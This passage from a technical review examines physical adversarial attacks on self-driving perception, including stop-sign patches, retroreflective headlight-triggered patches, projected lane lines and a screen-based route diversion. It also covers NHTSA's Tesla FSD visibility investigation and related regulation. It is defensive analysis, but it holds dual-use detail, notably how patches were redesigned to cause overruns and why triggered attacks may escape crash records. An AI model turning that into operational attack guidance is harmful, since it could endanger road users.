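Attacks triggered by the surroundings fit the claim least well, since the attacker needs neither to be present nor to time the attack. However, the attacker loses control over which vehicle is attacked and the chance to correct mistakes. In simulations by He and colleagues, the largest error they tested in placing the scratches reduced a daytime "farther" shift from 14.3% to 1.2%, although small errors left most of the effect intact. The retroreflective patch also remains somewhat noticeable, because the reflection that misleads the camera also made the sign look unnatural to people at night.

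## Tests on complete driving systems and commercial vehicles

Nearly all the success rates so far measure recognition errors. To find out whether these errors change how a car drives, researchers run the perception software together with the tracking, planning and control software that uses its output. In a closed-loop test, the car's movements also change what its sensors receive next, so an early error can grow or be corrected.

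Researchers have tested driving systems in simulators, on model cars and in production cars. Each setting leaves something out:

| Setting | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Whether the car brakes, overruns or takes a wrong turn, over many runs | Real optics, such as glare, scattering in the lens and the timing of a rolling shutter |
| Model car | How a real camera and real steering respond | Production software, road speeds and usually any second sensor |
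| Production car | What the manufacturer's own camera and software make of a sign | Everything that the dashboard does not display |

Simulators that leave out optical effects are especially limited for testing conditionally activated attacks, because most of the triggers are optical. A simulator that draws a sign as a flat picture cannot show whether headlights would activate a reflective patch. Researchers have to measure the effect on a real camera first and then add it to the simulation.

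### How later stages absorb a short error

A tracker usually needs several detections before it accepts a new object and several misses before it deletes an old one. The open driving platform Baidu Apollo requires four consecutive detections and six consecutive misses, according to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). At 20 frames a second, six misses take 0.3 seconds.

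If an attack hides a sign in 10% of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance that it hides the sign in six given frames in a row is 0.1 to the power of 6, or one in a million. If it hides the sign in 98% of frames, the chance is 89%. Real misses tend to come in runs, so the difference is smaller on the road, but it explains why a moderately successful attack can leave the driving unchanged.

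Planning software also filters out some errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo smooths the paths of other vehicles before predicting where they will go, and may make no prediction for an object that is hardly moving. An attack that relies on a false prediction for a parked car could therefore fail in Apollo, even if it works on a test system built from separately published models.

Sensor fusion probably also compensates for some errors, but there is little evidence of how many. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, researchers had tested only four on a system with fusion. Fusion can also spread a fault. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data in a recorded scene by one second, a detector that combined LiDAR and cameras missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

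The tracker makes timing harder for a hiding attack than for a creating attack. To hide a sign, the attacker has to start before the tracker accepts it and continue until the car can no longer stop in time. If the trigger comes late, the car will already have detected the sign while the attack was dormant. A creating attack only has to last until the tracker accepts the false object, after which the planner may brake at once.

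### Stop signs and a simulated car

Wang and colleagues tested whether published stop-sign patches, none of which had a dormant state, would make a complete driving system run the sign. They filmed printed signs outdoors at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often four object detectors missed the sign in each part of the approach. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 40 to 56 km/h and deleted the simulator's detections of the sign at the same rates.

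The detectors missed the signs in 5% to 71% of cases, depending on the patch and the detector. Yet the car never overran the stop line at speeds where it stopped properly for an ordinary sign.

Little of the 71% was due to the patch. The detector in that test, YOLOv2, never found even an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres. The published detection rates, averaged over the same distances, show that it missed the unaltered sign in 66% of cases, so the patch added only about five percentage points. A patch against YOLOv3 had more effect, but mostly at distances where the car did not yet need to brake. At 48 km/h, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the attacked sign in 90% of frames. The tracker was therefore still following the sign when the car had to start braking.

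Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patches to work best at the distances where a miss would matter:

| Detector | Misses, original patch | Overruns, original patch | Misses, redesigned patch | Overruns, redesigned patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% at 40 km/h |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% at 40 km/h, 100% at 48 km/h |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 10% at 40 km/h (after a further change), 80% at 48 km/h, 100% at 56 km/h |

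The redesigned patch for YOLOv5 caused fewer missed detections than the original patch for YOLOv2, but it made the car overrun in every run at 56 km/h. The average miss rate over the whole approach is therefore a poor guide to danger. Testers should look at the miss rate just beyond the car's braking distance.

The slow road tests left open whether higher speed helps the attacker. In the table's results it did, because a faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, where the sign looks smaller and the detectors were easier to fool. A faster car would still be harder to hit for an attacker who has to keep a laser on its camera.

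The zeros for the original patches need some caution, partly because the car could brake hard in those runs. When Wang and colleagues limited braking to 3.4 metres per second squared, close to comfortable braking, the original YOLOv5 patch caused overruns at 56 km/h in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open platform. With braking of 6 metres per second squared, it caused none. The researchers also deleted detections at random, whereas a real patch would cause more consecutive misses. The simulation may therefore have made it too easy for the tracker to keep tracking the sign.

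One of the original attacks, a patch worn on a shirt to hide a pedestrian from the detector, did cause collisions, in about 47% of simulated runs. The rate ranged from zero for two of the detectors at 40 km/h to 100% for YOLOv2 at the two higher speeds.

### When half a second is enough

In another simulation, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, drove a car towards a stop sign at 85 km/h in the widely used driving simulator CARLA. The car braked with constant force as soon as its detector's confidence that there was a stop sign was high enough. It stopped about 4 metres before an ordinary sign, but an altered sign delayed braking briefly, and the car stopped about 10 metres past it.

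The two stopping points were 14.6 metres apart, which a car covers in 0.6 seconds at 85 km/h. If the braking force was the same in both runs, the altered sign delayed detection by only about 0.6 seconds. The alteration was always active, but a trigger that hid the sign for the same time, just before the car would otherwise have detected it, should have the same effect.

The overrun depended as much on the braking rule as on the patch. When Romano Martinez and colleagues replaced the constant braking force with a rule that accounted for speed and distance, the car stopped 7 metres before the altered sign. Few drivers would approach a stop sign at 85 km/h, and at a lower speed the car would travel fewer metres during the same delay.

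Half a second can also be enough to disrupt a tracker that is already following an object. Apollo and Autoware both consider an object's type when they match a new detection to an existing track. Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" in recorded driving data. Their tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and deleted the car's track after half a second. The new track was still too short for the prediction software to use, so the system briefly predicted no path for the nearby car.

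This weakens the rule that a tracker protects against brief errors. A tracker handles missed detections well, but a wrong label can make it discard information it has already stored. The experiment used one tracker on recorded data and inserted the wrong labels directly, so it does not show that a physical trigger could produce those labels on cue or that they would change how a car drives.

### Triggers on small self-driving platforms

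Some systems have no tracker between the camera and the steering. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested two small vehicles that steer from a single camera, and took their main measurements on one of them. In each run, the vehicle followed a track normally for five seconds, and then a projector put false lane lines on the floor for the remaining eight seconds.

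The steering changed by 0.27 on average on the platform's own scale, compared with 0.72 when the steering command was overwritten directly. The change is measured from the average steering in normal driving, so an ordinary bend would also count. However, attacks that only delayed or dropped camera frames scored below 0.1, which suggests that most of the 0.27 came from the projection.

The vehicle drove correctly for five seconds before the trigger, but this did not appear to protect it. A system that had stored the position of the real lane lines might have resisted the attack better.

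The projection also left the computer's workload almost unchanged, shifting the frame rate by only 4%, while an attack that altered the pixels inside the computer cut it by 68.5%. Monitoring for an overloaded computer could therefore catch some intrusions but would probably miss a physical trigger. The vehicles moved at only 1 to 2 metres per second. Most of the other attacks in the study require an attacker to have already broken into the vehicle's software.

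### A display that responds to the victim

An attacker who can see how the victim reacts can succeed even if some attempts to cause an error fail. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes JackZebra, an attack meant to lead the victim to a different destination without a crash. A vehicle drives ahead of the victim with a screen on its rear, and the pattern on the screen changes to suit the route and in response to the victim's movements.

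Sun and colleagues tested the attack in CARLA on two end-to-end driving models, and it diverted each model on 34 of 39 routes. Across both models, success fell from 25 of 26 routes with one junction to 23 of 26 with two and 20 of 26 with three. Sun's team attributes most of the failures to simulator crashes, red lights that separated the vehicles, and narrow roads.

After the pattern changed, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction only about three quarters of the time. The other quarter would have been failures in a single brief attack, but here the attacker could correct them a moment later. Later stages of the driving system can tolerate a short error partly because the car observes the scene again, but an attacker who stays in front of the car can also try again.

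The attack could pause at red lights and stop signs. The vehicle ahead switched off its screen and the victim car resumed normal driving, so it obeyed all seven red lights. At two of five stop signs, it stopped behind the other vehicle but did not stop again at the line. Passengers might notice little, since the diverted car braked hard less often than a car driving the same route without the attack. But the study included no passengers, and an operator comparing the car's position with its planned route could notice the diversion at the first wrong turn.

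Sun and colleagues do not report simulated runs with a blank screen, so it is unclear how far the driving models would have followed the vehicle ahead without the pattern. The weather tests suggest that the pattern mattered. The victim followed the whole diverted route in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light, but did not complete it when heavy rain or a low sun changed how the pattern looked to its camera.

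In the physical test, a model car ran one of the two driving models with a command to go straight, while another car ahead of it showed patterns on a phone screen. In the first of two indoor settings, the steering averaged 20.5 degrees to the left with one pattern, 13.1 degrees to the right with another, and 1.4 degrees with no pattern. The patterns followed a fixed sequence, so the test shows that a real camera can pick up the effect, but only the simulator tests provide evidence that the attack can correct the victim's course along the way.

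### Sign memory in production cars

Researchers have tested sign recognition in production cars since at least 2019. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) used altered speed-limit signs and describes its result as the first successful physical attack on a commercial system.

Ningfei Wang, who led the 2023 simulations, also led a broader test on four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). The team reproduced always-active patches from three earlier studies and tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from the cars. They drove at 8 km/h in bright afternoon sun.

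Only 2 of the 30 combinations of patch, sign and car worked. Both made the same car miss a stop sign in all three runs. The original studies had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against models that the patches were not designed for. Each combination was run only three times, so one that always failed could still have a true success rate as high as 63%. But 84 of the 90 runs failed, which leaves little doubt that the patches worked much less well on these cars overall.

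The researchers displayed a sign in front of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. They had stored the sign's type and position, and deleted this information only after passing the sign's location. Ordinary tracking retains a hidden object for about three seconds at most.

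Sign memory makes hiding harder and creating easier. Divide the approach to a sign into *m* intervals, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let *x*ᵢ be the attack's success rate in interval *i*. If the intervals are independent, then:

chance of hiding a sign until the car passes it = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₘ

chance of creating a sign that the car stores = 1 − (1 − *x*₁) × (1 − *x*₂) × … × (1 − *x*ₘ)

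With five intervals and a 50% success rate in each, hiding would work 3% of the time and creating 97% of the time if the intervals were independent. These values are extreme because the intervals are not really independent. A patch that fails in one interval because of the light will probably fail in the next. If all five always succeeded or failed together, both chances would be 50%.

When Wang and colleagues applied this calculation to outdoor measurements of the three hiding patches, the average success rates fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1%, and from 47.5% to 5.2%. The calculation gave 87.6% for the creating attack from one of the same studies.

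Sign memory strengthens the earlier doubt about triggered hiding attacks that begin within 15 metres of the sign, because the car may already have stored the real one. A false sign would need to appear for only about a second, and the car would then keep it after the trigger had stopped. This would also defeat a simple fault check that compares the current picture with the stored sign only while the attack is active. Nobody has confirmed the prediction about false signs on these cars, because the researchers tried only hiding attacks.

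Sign memory does not fully explain the low success rate. The car that missed the stop signs had sign memory, and no patch worked on the one car without it. Differences between the recognition models must also matter, but the manufacturers do not publish those models.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure counts all sales by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands, so the study is better treated as evidence about those four cars.

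### Headlight-activated patches on two production cars

Tsuruoka and colleagues had more success with their retroreflective patch. They drove a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note towards a Japanese 30 km/h sign 20 times each, starting 50 metres away and driving at 5 km/h. With the patch, the Yaris failed to recognise the sign in 60% of runs and the e-Note in 75%. Without it, the Yaris failed in 5% of runs and the e-Note in 10%. In the examples shown, the Yaris kept displaying the previous limit of 50 km/h, and the e-Note displayed 60 km/h.

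Twenty runs are too few to say which car is more vulnerable. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78% for the Yaris and from 53% to 89% for the e-Note.

Both rates are lower than the rates above 93% that the same researchers measured on their own models at long range. The researchers suggest that the production systems' memory is the likely reason. They describe that memory as very short, but three of the cars in the earlier study stored a sign for at least a minute. They did not test whether the Yaris or the e-Note has such a memory.

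If these cars do store signs, the 60% result is more worrying than it looks. The approach takes 36 seconds at 5 km/h, and detecting the sign correctly for about a second could have been enough to store it, so the patch would have had to work almost continuously in the successful runs. That is plausible for a patch that is active whenever the headlights are on, but much harder for an attacker who has to aim a beam. At normal speed the car would have only a few seconds to recognise the sign, which might help the attacker.

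Tsuruoka and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study in which patches targeting speed-limit signs failed completely on production cars. The comparison suggests that the retroreflective material made the difference but does not prove it, because the two studies used different cars, signs and lighting.

Neither study measured a change in driving. In the broader test, cars that support speed-limit signs display a new limit only after passing the sign, so a researcher in the car sees the final result but not when the software first detected the sign or how confident it was. A wrong display could come from a missed sign, a wrong label or a rule about what to show the driver. The researcher also can't tell from the display whether the car would have changed its speed.

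Tsuruoka and colleagues argue that a misread sign directly affects speed control. They say they could not test this on an open-source driving system because Apollo and Autoware have no built-in sign recognition and OpenPilot's is experimental. A manufacturer could run the test on a closed track with a patched sign, recording the car's internal detections, braking commands and display.

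## Records from vehicles in service

Cars on public roads encounter fog, low sun and dirty lenses every day, and regulators and manufacturers record some of the cases in which the software failed to detect these conditions. These records cover far more vehicles than any experiment. But they consist mostly of crashes, the conditions were uncontrolled, and the cause was usually the weather rather than an attack.

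### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

The largest public case concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to keep watching the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this form of obstruction detection a degradation detection system.

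In March 2026 NHTSA opened engineering analysis EA26002 to find out how well Tesla's FSD software works. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to the opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). An engineering analysis follows a preliminary evaluation and is normally the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or presses for a recall. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the agency typically takes up to 18 months to complete one, so a decision would come by about September 2027.

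| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | Fatal crash with FSD in use |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts work on an update to the degradation detection system |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation after four crashes |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, now with nine crashes |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 detailed requests for information |
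| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA gives Tesla until 23 September for eight of the answers |

The nine crashes killed one person and injured another. The person killed was a pedestrian hit by a 2021 Model Y, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The perception system and the software meant to recognise a poor view therefore failed together.

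A late warning can be almost as useless as none, because recognising the problem and alerting the driver both use up time:

time left for the driver = time from first loss of visibility to impact − time to recognise the loss − time to issue the alert

If a car drives into a dust cloud eight seconds before it would hit a stopped lorry, and the software takes six seconds to recognise the dust and one to sound an alert, the driver has one second left to react. A test that checked only whether the software detected the dust would count this hypothetical case as a success.

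Tesla told NHTSA that its update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it installed. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented those three, and it suggests that the update would have made no difference to the other six. When the engineering analysis began, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had received it.

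Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Nine crashes also can't show how often the software fails, because when it warns the driver in time, there is usually no crash to investigate. Suppose that a detector recognises 99% of dangerous losses of visibility, and that an unrecognised one is 100 times as likely to end in a crash as a recognised one. Out of 100,000 such events, the 1,000 missed would cause about as many crashes as the 99,000 recognised, so the detector would have failed in about half of the crashes investigated. The nine crashes show that the failure happens in ordinary conditions and can be fatal, but estimating its frequency would also require records of uneventful drives.

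### What the agency has asked for

Some of the missing figures may be in Tesla's answers to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA asks how long the software takes to recognise each kind of poor visibility, then to alert the driver, and then to disengage. It also asks how far ahead the cameras can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

Several requests concern false alarms. NHTSA asks for the number of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms for two versions of the software, and the number of training examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real cases. Designers of dirty-lens detectors face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed detections.

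In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any study of how the changes affect drivers. Based on the circumstances of the nine crashes, the agency suspects that drivers may not have known that FSD was performing poorly or that they had to intervene. A driver watching the road through the same glare may easily miss a silent yellow message.

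Drivers may also have expected too much of the system. The letter lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, with a question about whether each implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

The letter drew the most attention for a request about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects hazards cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title because the document is not public.

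Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the radar document, the individual crashes, driver alerts and false alarms. By early December 2026 there was no news of a recall or of the end of the investigation.

### Tesla's side of the case

Most of what Tesla has told NHTSA is secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to permanently withhold the marked parts of the company's first response. It argued that these parts describe how FSD works in reduced visibility and how Tesla investigates incidents, and that competitors could use them to improve their products. A later response is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Land Line reported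 in *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* that nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were either completely redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction.

This secrecy may make it harder for an attacker to learn how the detector works, although Tesla doesn't make that argument in its letter. It also prevents anyone outside Tesla and the agency from checking the estimate of three crashes out of nine.

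According to the NHTSA document that closed the preliminary evaluation, Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a new capability called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. NHTSA has now asked for the test results and a list of the vehicles that have the feature. Even if the feature works as described, it would presumably help less in fog or dust, which scatter much of the light from an object before it reaches the camera.

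Musk told Electrek that cameras alone are safer than cameras combined with ordinary radar, because the radar adds more noise than useful signal. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better still, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replied that such radars had been available for years.

Musk's objection is serious, since when two sensors disagree, the system has to choose between them, and a wrong choice can cause needless braking. But a second type of sensor should help most with crashes like those in which FSD never detected a vehicle ahead, because fog and glare affect radar far less than they affect cameras.

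### A blindness detector that was not running

In a smaller case with a different cause, Tesla recalled some Model S, X, 3 and Y cars because they could not detect when the camera in the door pillar, the post between the front and rear doors, was blocked. Because of a scheduling mistake, the neural network that detects blindness ran on that camera only when the driver had FSD switched on, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection*. Drivers who used only the simpler Autosteer functions therefore had no blindness detection for it. Judging by the version numbers, the fault lasted for most of a year of software releases.

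None of the image collections used to test soiling detectors would have exposed this fault, because the car would have given no warning even if the network had scored perfectly on every image. A tester has to cover the camera on a real car in every driving mode and check that an alert appears.

The fault violated UN Regulation 79, which covers steering systems. According to Tesla, the regulation requires that when a camera is blinded, the car must alert the driver and must not change lanes. Tesla's approval under the regulation also required each camera to be assessed separately.

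Tesla says the risk is limited because its cameras' views overlap and its software combines them over time, so a car can still change lanes safely without the pillar camera. Blindness detection also kept working on all the other cameras. Tesla therefore sees no unreasonable risk "if only the pillar camera is blocked". It corrected the fault with an over-the-air software update. Writing about an earlier Tesla recall, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) points out that a high completion rate for such an update shows that the cars received it, not that it worked.

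The argument about overlap is reasonable when a single leaf or splash of mud blocks one camera, but not when neighbouring cameras are impaired together. Fog, one of the conditions in the NHTSA investigation, affects every camera at once, so overlapping cameras all lose the same information. An attacker who covered one camera could also cover its neighbour. Assessing each camera separately, as the regulation requires, lets the car detect that it has lost some redundancy before a second camera fails.

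### Why glare and fog bear on attacks

NHTSA's account of the nine crashes describes common road conditions and does not suggest that anybody tampered with a car or a sign. The crashes are relevant to attacks because a car has no separate detectors for malicious light or dirt. The software that detects sun glare would also have to detect an attacker's lamp, and the streak from a scratched lens looks much like ordinary flare. If the software in millions of cars misses glare that lasts long enough to cause a crash, it can't be relied on to detect a fainter or shorter disturbance.

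If a manufacturer trains its detector on more pictures of fog, sun and dust, the detector will get better in those conditions. It might still fail when faced with a coloured stripe from a laser, which looks like none of them. Passing a test in natural conditions is a reasonable minimum requirement for a detector, but it is weak evidence that the detector can resist somebody who is trying to avoid detection.

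Software that fails in fog could still do well against a crude obstruction with a clear outline, such as a patch of mud or a sticker. Fog may be harder to recognise because it reduces contrast gradually and has no edges.

Neither inference applies to attacks that alter only a sign, such as the retroreflective patch, because the camera's view stays clear.

### What would enter the record after an attack

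NHTSA's definition of the crashes it is looking for could keep an attack from being recorded as one. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, such as airborne matter or light sources that stop it from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Rain and darkness may fall outside the definition, because the car has wipers and headlights. An attacker's laser or lamp could fit it, because the definition does not depend on the light's source or purpose.

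A crash counts only if the vehicle detects the condition, an assessment after the crash reveals it, or a customer alleges it. All three might miss a trigger that lasts a second or two. The car's software may discard such a brief disturbance as noise, the driver may see nothing if the light is infrared, and an investigator who visits the next day finds an ordinary sign in daylight.

Many successful attacks would not cause a crash. A car that misses a speed-limit sign usually drives too fast for a while, and a car that brakes for a nonexistent stop sign usually annoys the driver behind it. Drivers seldom report either error, and both also happen when there is no attacker.

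Researchers carried out all the conditionally activated attacks described in the earlier sections. Crash records are a poor way to find out whether anyone else has used one on a public road. If one attack in 20 caused a reportable crash, and investigators identified the true cause of one such crash in 10, there would be one confirmed case for every 200 attacks, on average. The real proportions are unknown, but an absence of confirmed cases would be consistent with either no attempts or a fair number of them.

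Video and logs of the kind NHTSA has requested for each Tesla crash could settle whether an attack caused a particular crash. A coloured stripe that appears in a few frames, or a sign that turns white as the headlights reach it, would still be visible in the original recording after the trigger had gone. A log that contained only the software's conclusions would record the misread sign but not the cause.

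### Traffic cones on driverless taxis

People can also use obstruction detection to disrupt a vehicle. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless Waymo and Cruise taxis to protest against the services' planned expansion. The cars stopped and did not move until somebody removed the cone.

The vehicles behaved roughly as their designers would want. A cone on the bonnet blocks part of the view and looks like an obstacle immediately ahead, and either is a good reason not to drive. No detector failed, and no model misclassified an object. The protesters knew that the cars were designed not to drive when they detected a problem, and used this to immobilise them.

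The cone method differs greatly from the laser and patch attacks. It requires no knowledge of the camera or the recognition model, and it has no dormant state because the cone works as soon as it is in place. Everyone nearby can see the cone, and anyone can remove it. The method worked for the protesters because they wanted to be seen and only needed to stop the car.

The cones and the Tesla crashes are reasons for opposite design changes. In the crashes, the degradation detection system reacted too late or not at all, which supports a lower threshold and a quicker response. But anybody with a cone, a cloth or perhaps a bright lamp can stop a car that halts at the first sign of trouble, possibly in front of an ambulance. An attacker using light could do this from a distance and leave nothing on the bonnet to explain the stop.

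A less disruptive response can reduce the harm from unnecessary stops without making the detector less sensitive. A moving car can often pull over instead of stopping in its lane. A remote operator can look through the other cameras and decide whether the car may move, though somebody still has to remove the cone. To judge such a system, a regulator needs to know how often it stops without good reason, how long it blocks the road, and how often it fails to stop when it should.

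### What the rules require

UN vehicle regulations, which many countries outside the United States apply, divide duties according to who is driving. Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, in which the human remains responsible throughout. According to the introduction published by UNECE, the UN commission responsible for these regulations, such a system may be unable to recognise certain environmental conditions, and the driver is expected to be in control at all times. The introduction also separates duties that the system must always meet from duties that circumstances may prevent it from meeting. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the regulation with a system that sometimes fails to recognise fog, provided that the driver can step in. The Tesla crashes cast doubt on whether drivers can do so, because a driver who gets no warning may not realise they need to.

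Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the system is in primary control. UNECE restricts its use to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, and the original version also set a limit of 60 km/h. Because the driver may be doing something else, the regulation is stricter about impaired sensing. The manufacturer must have a strategy for detecting and responding to conditions that shorten the sensors' range, for example by having the vehicle slow down or the system hand back control. The manufacturer must also demonstrate, by complying with Regulation 155, that cyberattacks do not undermine the system.

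Regulation 155, UNECE's general cybersecurity regulation, requires manufacturers to identify and manage risks across a vehicle's life. It defines cybersecurity as protection against threats to electrical or electronic components. Malicious code in a LiDAR clearly falls within that definition. A patch on a public road sign is harder to classify because it leaves every component of the car untouched and working as designed. A manufacturer could argue that the patch is a perception problem covered by the safety rules, but a safety engineer could reply that those rules deal with weather and wear, not deliberate attacks. Regulators could close this gap by stating which assessment must cover physical attacks on what the sensors detect.

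A 2026 proposal would exempt a lane-keeping system from Regulation 157 if it already has approval under a new UN regulation on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a proposal on Regulation 171 that includes monitoring of vehicles in service and mandatory reports of safety-critical occurrences to the approval authorities. Most triggered attacks would go unreported if a misread sign that doesn't lead to a crash doesn't count as a safety-critical occurrence.

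In July 2026, China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for highly automated vehicles, which takes effect a year later. According to Digital Trends, the standard sets requirements for safety processes and hazard response, with confirmatory tests by outside organisations.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates afterwards if it suspects a problem. Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind the certification and of Tesla's decisions about which federal standards do not apply to such a car (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The FSD investigation concerns whether a warning reaches the driver in time. A Cybercab has no driver to warn, so if its cameras are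 blinded, the car has to recognise this and bring itself to a safe stop.
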